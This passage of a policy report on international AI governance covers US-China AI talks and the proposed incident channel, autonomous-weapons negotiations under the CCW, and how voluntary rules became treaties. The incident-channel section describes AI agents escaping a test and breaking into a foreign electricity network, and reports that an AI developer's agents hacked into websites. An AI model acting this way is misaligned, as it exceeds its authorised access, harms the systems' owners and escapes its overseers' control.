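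The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks as a major part of the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

The meeting produced no joint text. In their separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest. There was no second round of talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the channel nor the State Department post of one of the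 officials who had led the American side lasted beyond the change of administration in Washington.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, but both governments included the point in their written summaries of the meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this affirmation the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

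The Lima statement is very narrow. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an incoming attack, a president who then ordered a launch would still have kept human control over the decision, despite acting on false information. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and want the two countries to agree on red lines instead. The statement includes no such red lines and no way for either government to check the other's systems.

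### The dialogue announced in September 2026

Official talks on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to restart them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the new dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. Both are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, but neither is a specialist in AI. They also run their countries' trade negotiations, so a breakdown in those talks could easily interrupt the dialogue.

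Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Bessent and He held the first session of the dialogue during that week's trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

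Both governments published the outcome when Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The two texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical. They provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's text used "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

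In both texts, the governments only agreed to establish the channel, and they did not define an incident.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel is meant to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company's network, China's government would see an intrusion from the United States into critical infrastructure and might retaliate. The scenario is plausible because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

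The governments would first have to agree on what triggers a notice. The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). That could include all or only some of the following: a stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents, and a market crash. If each government decides for itself what to report, it can withhold anything embarrassing. In the electricity example, the trigger would have to cover an intrusion that has caused no visible damage, because a notice sent after the damage would come too late.

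Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In the example, the US government would send the warning, but the company would first have to tell it about the escape. The channel would work much better if each country's law required developers to report such incidents. The Chinese electricity company might notice the intrusion before the American developer did, so it would help if China could use the channel to ask whether an American model was responsible.

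The governments have not published a format for the notices. At a minimum, the US government would need to identify the affected systems and say when the intrusion began and whether the company had stopped its agents. A 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents specifies similar contents for its notices and could serve as a model. But a detailed notice about AI could reveal how the agents got past their safeguards, which a rival could exploit, so governments would probably send less information than the receiver wanted.

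The receiver's response is also unsettled. China could block the agents' traffic, warn other companies and delay any retaliation while it investigated. It would not have to believe the notice, since a government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Technical records that Chinese investigators could compare with their own would make the notice more credible. China might also not respond. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

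Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In mid-November, the American state broadcaster VOA reported, citing Reuters, that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By 3 December, there was no known report that the session had taken place or that the channel had opened.

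The two militaries have their own crisis contacts. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These contacts might be a fallback for the AI channel in an emergency, but their work includes unsafe encounters between armed forces, which require different expertise.

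### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also said in the interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

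If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone could not choose a target by itself, but if they must be involved only in launching major operations, a general could approve an offensive and leave each strike to the machines. The Czech news site Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the American government had not explained which kind of involvement would be enough.

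The understanding rests on Bessent's word alone because, according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. In China's account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is compatible with what Bessent described but does not mention military decisions. Xi had also said almost the same thing in Washington in September, so his statement is weak evidence of a new agreement.

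Bessent may well be right, since leaders often agree on things in private. But China could later deny the understanding without contradicting anything it has published. Even if an unwritten agreement can be legally binding, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open, there is no sign that Trump and Xi meant to create a legal duty.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their content or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he would accept limits he negotiates directly with Xi but not limits set by an international body.

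| Meeting | Written text | Do the two accounts match? | What became operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries | No, each stressed its own complaints | Nothing after a single round of talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | The same commitment in both summaries | Yes | Nothing; the statement created no mechanism |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two nearly identical texts | Yes, except for the term "super intelligence" | The dialogue, which had held one session; the incident channel had not opened by mid-November |
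| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None on military decisions | No, only the American account mentions them | Nothing reported |

### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries take part in Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains.

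The signatories agreed to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry depends on. They also agreed to set up working groups, including one on security, according to the Turkish news site Anews. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

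"Secure" here means that the partners can obtain chips and materials and keep the most sensitive technology from rivals. It does not cover how AI models behave, and a company could comply with every reported provision and still release a model it had never tested. But the declaration has a published text and planned working groups, which is more than the Shenzhen understanding has.

Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said the initiative was not meant to isolate any country. That statement is hard to reconcile with American chip policy. The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and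 two Chinese ministries protested.

States that compete over technology can still reach agreements on safety. The United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union throughout their arms control negotiations. But the Pax Silica declaration could make it harder to negotiate a treaty that limits how much computation AI developers can use. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips were, and several Pax Silica members make or buy large numbers of them. China would be unlikely to trust chip records kept by a group that was set up without it.

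### Whether an accord has to start with these two countries

AI100, a research project at Stanford University, concluded in November 2026 that rules to address AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. AI100 also criticised both countries for treating AI as a contest they must win. The argument that both must cooperate is strong, because if the other 190 or so countries banned a dangerous kind of training, American and Chinese companies could continue most of it. Neither country is likely to restrain its own companies for long if the other country's companies continue.

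If AI100 is right, the prospects for an accord are poor. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some Chinese experts are also cautious. One, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises.

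One argument for starting an accord without the United States and China is that they have been slow to agree. More than two years after the Geneva meeting, they had agreed only on a sentence about nuclear weapons and a channel that did not yet work. If a treaty needed both countries' ratification, either could block it. Other countries can already regulate what companies sell in their markets, as the EU does through the AI Act.

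Some of them can also influence the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI systems use. Their governments could in theory make exports conditional on safety rules, but they have mostly coordinated export policy with the United States. Using this influence against American companies would risk a serious dispute with an ally they rely on for defence.

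Which countries an accord needs depends on its purpose. Limits on training the most capable models would achieve little without the United States and China. But other countries could agree among themselves on rules for testing before sale and for reporting incidents, and these would apply to American and Chinese companies operating in their markets.

These countries could also prepare material for the two powers to use. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments might find it easier to adopt tests others had already tried than to write their own, provided China trusted them. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according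 to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump rejects global regulation. For now, both governments accept only direct talks as a format for negotiating limits.

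## Military AI: from guiding principles toward a weapons treaty

Most of the agreements described so far leave out military AI. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, exempts national defence. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its 128 parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of possible rules for them. In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but did not agree that it should be legally binding.

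### The eleven guiding principles

The CCW's parties decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The first took place in Geneva in May 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party can take part.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles drafted by the group. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can hold a machine to account. States should use these weapons within a responsible chain of command, review whether new weapons are lawful, assess risks during design and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. Other principles protect the technology,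 for instance by discouraging policies that would hamper its peaceful use.

Under the principle closest to the later dispute, human-machine interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law, but this interaction can take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. An officer who approves every strike and one who releases a hundred drones after a legal briefing could both claim to satisfy the principle. This vagueness is probably why every party could accept the principles.

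### The draft text and what negotiators removed

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft rules before anyone decided whether they would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it as governments commented. In September 2026 he said the group had had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

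Defining the weapons was one of the hardest tasks. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, Robert in den Bosch stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone built for reconnaissance would therefore qualify if it could also attack by itself.

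Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on who selects the target. If soldiers pick out a particular tank formation and send a missile at it, the missile may fall outside the definition. A drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls within the definition, because it selects which tanks to hit.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also listed practical measures for exercising human judgement and control, and required testing in realistic and variable conditions.

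Negotiators weakened the text in the final week. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. The text kept a general requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability.

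All 128 parties accepted the result on 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). But Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations, even where they used the word "must", and that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument.

### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus instead of the usual two-thirds vote, so a single objection blocks any proposal, including a treaty. A state that dislikes a text can still let it through by staying silent.

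The rule also applies to procedure, so an objector has many chances to cause delay. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. The meeting's president had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of the November 2026 Review Conference. Russia's procedural objections also forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

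A state seldom has to use its veto at the end of negotiations, because other delegations first remove whatever it is likely to reject, as they did in September.

A serious argument for consensus is that the major military powers might leave the CCW if others could outvote them, and Japan and South Korea value the forum because those powers take part. But a state does not need a veto to protect itself, since a treaty cannot bind it unless it ratifies. The veto also lets it stop other states from adopting a treaty among themselves in the same forum.

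### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start negotiations on binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Varella, 2025, in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). By August 2026 the number had risen to more than 70, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

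The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker decision. The parties have two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who runs a group that campaigns on international law, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

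Russia led the opposition, and the United States and Israel also resisted a binding commitment. Diplomats accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that week (the understanding that rests on Bessent's account), but they still did not support a treaty.

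Reports conflict on the European position. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. This may be because France said in September that a new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work toward whatever mandate could win consensus.

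### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how isolated the opponents are. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions | States opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
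| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly then adopted the resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC described that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

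These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up informal consultations in New York. A government could vote for either without favouring new law, as the United States did before it changed its vote in 2025. About 100 states asked for binding rules at the Review Conference, which is still a large majority of the CCW's parties even if a few of the 100 are not parties.

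### Negotiating outside the consensus forum

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, issued a statement whose title ends "We must take the issue elsewhere". The best-known precedent for negotiating outside the CCW is the landmine ban. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Governments used the same approach for cluster munitions in 2008.

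The CCW has produced no new limits on weapons themselves in 30 years, as Antena 3 reports, although its parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions.

Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW could organise their own conference or ask the General Assembly to convene one. When Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. That would stop a single state from blocking the start of talks, but Article 8 requires states to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

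Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. The main objection to a treaty outside the CCW is that Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join, just as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine ban. Such a treaty could still restrain its own parties and make autonomous weapons harder to defend politically. But autonomous weapons are probably more important to military planners than landmines were in 1997, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left even the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

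### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also agreed voluntary texts on military AI that cover far more than autonomous weapons, including software that recommends targets to a human commander. According to Antena 3, Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If a person approves each strike, such a system is outside the CCW's definition of autonomous weapons, so a treaty on those weapons might not affect it.

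The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and revised it that November. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, each of which has produced its own document.

| Text | Endorsers | Notable absences | What endorsers agreed |
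|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | China, India, Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-risk uses, training, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that malfunction |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite, and Israel | A call to develop national strategies and use military AI responsibly |
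| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China, Russia | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, risk assessments and legal reviews |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information where national security allows |

The Political Declaration is the most practical of the four because it sets out specific measures for armed forces, such as training personnel not to trust a system's output too readily and testing systems throughout their life. But it says only that states "should" take these measures, and each government judges its own compliance. It does not prohibit any weapon. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that provision in the revision.

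Support for the REAIM documents has fallen as relations between the large powers have worsened. China declined to endorse the Seoul text, but two months later it joined President Biden in Lima in affirming human control over nuclear weapons, so the text's nuclear passage alone does not explain China's refusal. The 2026 document was no more binding than the earlier ones, yet neither the United States nor China endorsed it, so keeping a text non-binding does not guarantee their support.

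### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to ban any that target people. It finds it hard to imagine using such a weapon in a realistic battle without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because the weapon might not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the technology.

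For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would exclude objects that are only temporarily lawful targets, such as a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but, unlike a tank, it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

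Opponents reply that humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate weapons and excessive civilian harm, whatever technology an army uses. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

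Opponents of a treaty are right that the law already prohibits using a weapon among civilians if it cannot distinguish them from soldiers. Greater precision could also save lives, and a treaty might forbid a system that performs better than frightened soldiers. But existing law does not specify which decisions a person must make. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and two armies could reasonably disagree about whether that means checking every target or only setting the area and duration of an attack. Twelve years of argument over human control suggest that the law has not settled the question.

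Even a precise treaty would be difficult to enforce. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, so someone inspecting the aircraft might not be able to tell which it was. This is a reason to doubt that every state would comply, but many rules of war are equally hard to verify in advance.

### Why the principles have not become a treaty

Governments took five years from their first meeting to endorse the guiding principles and another seven to agree on a fuller text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued at the conference that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, and she rejected an American proposal for a five-year process, RBC-Ukraine reported. The main obstacle to a treaty is that several military powers do not want the duties it would create.

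The phrase "without prejudging its nature" helped keep those powers in the talks. It let supporters draft something that could become a treaty while opponents treated it as a technical reference. But it also postponed the hardest question, whether the text would become a treaty, until after supporters had given up some of their most important provisions to reach consensus. They got no negotiating mandate in return, and the new mandate leaves the question open until 2028.

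Governments that negotiated outside the CCW could still adopt the September text's definition and restore the provisions on human control that the consensus rule had forced them to remove. Negotiators of an AI Safety Accord would similarly have to decide whether to require consensus to adopt its text. If they did, a government that never intended to ratify the accord could weaken it for everyone else.

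## How earlier voluntary rules became treaties, and how long it took

In other fields, governments have turned voluntary rules into binding treaties. Guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents became a convention in 21 months because the Chernobyl disaster happened during that time, while a voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals took about 15 years to become one. Of the ten treaties compared below, nine entered into force between one month and just over seven years after governments adopted them or opened them for signature. The tenth, a ban on nuclear tests, has still not entered into force after 30 years. The number of ratifications a treaty needed affected how long it took less than which states had to ratify and how much they had to change.

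| Treaty | Formal negotiations | Adopted or opened for signature | Needed for entry into force | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | About 3 years | 1 July 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Convention 108 (data protection) | About 4 years | 28 January 1981 | 5 Council of Europe members | 1 October 1985 | 4 years 8 months |
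| Early Notification Convention (nuclear accidents) | About 2 months | 26 September 1986 | 3 states | 27 October 1986 | 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 9 months | 16 September 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption | 1 January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years | 13 January 1993 | 65 states | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
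| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 2 years 8 months | 24 September 1996 | All 44 states on a list | Not in force | Over 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | About 2½ years | 11 December 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 16 February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Rotterdam Convention (hazardous chemicals) | About 2½ years | 10 September 1998 | 50 ratifications | 24 February 2004 | 5 years 5 months |
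| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | About 4½ years | 23 November 2001 | 5 states, 3 of them Council of Europe members | 1 July 2004 | 2 years 7 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 4 years | 12 December 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 4 November 2016 | Just under 11 months |

The Kyoto dates come from the United Nations, the treaty's depositary. The Paris date comes from its depositary notice, *Paris Agreement* (2016), and the Montreal dates come from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

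The Council of Europe's AI convention has the same threshold for entry into force as its cybercrime convention but is gaining ratifications more slowly. Just over two years after opening for signature, the cybercrime convention had four ratifications. Convention 108 had one at the same stage, as did the AI convention in October 2026.

### Negotiation time and ratification time

Governments have to agree with one another to negotiate a treaty, and then each has to win over its own parliament and industries, and often change its laws, to ratify it. A treaty can therefore be negotiated quickly and ratified slowly, or the reverse.

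Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for about 12 years, largely because they wanted inspectors to have access to military sites and private chemical plants. Ratification then took four years, because many states needed new laws to let the inspectors in. The negotiators had expected this and ruled out entry into force in the first two years. The Kyoto Protocol took less than three years to negotiate but more than seven to enter into force.

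The start of negotiations can also be hard to date. Diplomats in Geneva began substantive talks on the nuclear test ban in January 1994, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. But they had set up a body on the subject in 1982 and then argued for years about its mandate. Counted from 1982, the negotiations took 14 years. The talks on autonomous weapons are at a stage similar to those years of argument, because they still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

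Weak duties usually make ratification faster. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, writes that a treaty has to be strict enough to be useful, but not so strict that states will not ratify it. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target, so most governments could join without first passing new laws. In the UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016), Patricia Espinosa, then the UN's climate chief, called the speed with which the agreement took effect unprecedented in recent experience.

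### A fixed number of ratifications

If a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications to enter into force, no single state can block it. Sweden, France, Spain, Norway and West Germany brought Convention 108 into force. All but Spain already had data protection laws, and Spain did not pass one until 1992, so having a law ready helped but was not essential. The first five states to ratify the Budapest Convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. The United States, home to most of the large internet companies, joined more than two years after the convention entered into force.

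The risk is that a treaty enters into force without the states that matter most. The Union of International Associations, which compiles an encyclopedia of world problems, warns that a treaty may do little if it applies only between a few countries. The Budapest Convention avoided this problem because more states kept joining.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed a set number of ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It did not require ratification by France or China, which also had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. If it had, its entry into force could have been delayed by another 22 years.

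### A share of emissions or consumption

A ratification threshold based on each state's share of a problem gives more weight to the states that cause most of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only the emissions of industrialised countries counted toward the required 55 per cent. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of these emissions, so it could not block the treaty alone. But after President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in 2001, the other countries, with 64 per cent between them, could not reach the threshold without Russia's share of about 17 per cent, which gave Russia a veto.

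The 55th party, Iceland, joined on 23 May 2002, but the Protocol still needed Russia's ratification, which Russia deposited two and a half years later, on 18 November 2004. By then the Protocol had 128 parties, more than twice the number it needed, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004). Russia's position gave it bargaining power. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Australia also refused to ratify at first, but nobody needed to bargain with it because it had only 2.1 per cent of the emissions, according to the MCTIC's *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010), a table from Brazil's science ministry.

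The Paris Agreement had a similar rule but counted the emissions of every country. The United States and China joined together in September 2016 and accounted for about 38 per cent of emissions. The EU's ratification a month later took the total past the required 55 per cent. A threshold of this kind can therefore be met very quickly if the largest states cooperate, but it does not keep them in the treaty. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* lists 194 remaining parties.

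The Montreal Protocol's negotiators set a target date of 1 January 1989 for it to enter into force. If too few states had ratified by then, it would enter into force 90 days after enough had. Governments deposited 30 ratifications by the end of 1988, 14 of them in December, including eight on the same day. The target date probably helped, although the European Community and its members also coordinated their timing. Each party also had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year, so a country that stayed out risked losing customers.

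### A list of states that must all ratify

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The ban would be much less useful to its members if a state that might build nuclear weapons stayed outside it, but any one of the 44 can block the treaty for everyone.

Nine of the states that must ratify the test-ban treaty before it can enter into force have not ratified it or no longer count as having done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* puts total ratifications at 178, enough to meet any of the other numerical thresholds. India objected to the list of required states during the negotiations and has never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but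 withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Such a list is hard to satisfy. If each of 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95^44). In reality, the decisions are not independent, because India and Pakistan watch each other, as do China and the United States. One refusal therefore makes others more likely, but one ratification could also lead to several.

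The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force, but the treaty has had some effect. Its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of sensors, though inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site under the treaty until it enters into force. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested nuclear weapons. The other nuclear powers have relied on voluntary moratoria. In a text for a 2025 conference on the treaty, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2025), governments pointed out that these moratoria are not permanent or legally binding in the way the treaty would be. They also regretted that the nuclear powers that had yet to ratify had made no tangible progress since 2023.

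### From nuclear accident guidelines to a convention

In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents a government should report to its neighbours and what information it should give them. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell other countries. It acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

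Government experts met in Vienna that July and August and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. They worked from the IAEA's guidelines, so they did not have to start by arguing about what a report should contain. The IAEA's members adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the accident. The notification convention entered into force a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states and let them consent by signature alone.

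The Early Notification Convention requires a state to immediately inform the IAEA and any countries that could be affected if an accident could release significant radiation across a border. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause and the spread of the radiation as it learns more. The convention does not define "significant", so the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement about whether to report. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons.

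Governments could agree within months of Chernobyl on a duty to warn other countries, partly because the convention did not require any country to close or alter a reactor. Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Countries enforced it mainly by reviewing one another's reports, and the IAEA's detailed safety standards remained voluntary for most purposes.

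### From voluntary consent to the Rotterdam Convention

In the 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with little capacity to assess the danger. The UN's food agency adopted a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme adopted the London Guidelines on trade in chemicals. Korula's paper cites both as examples of legal instruments that were not formal agreements.

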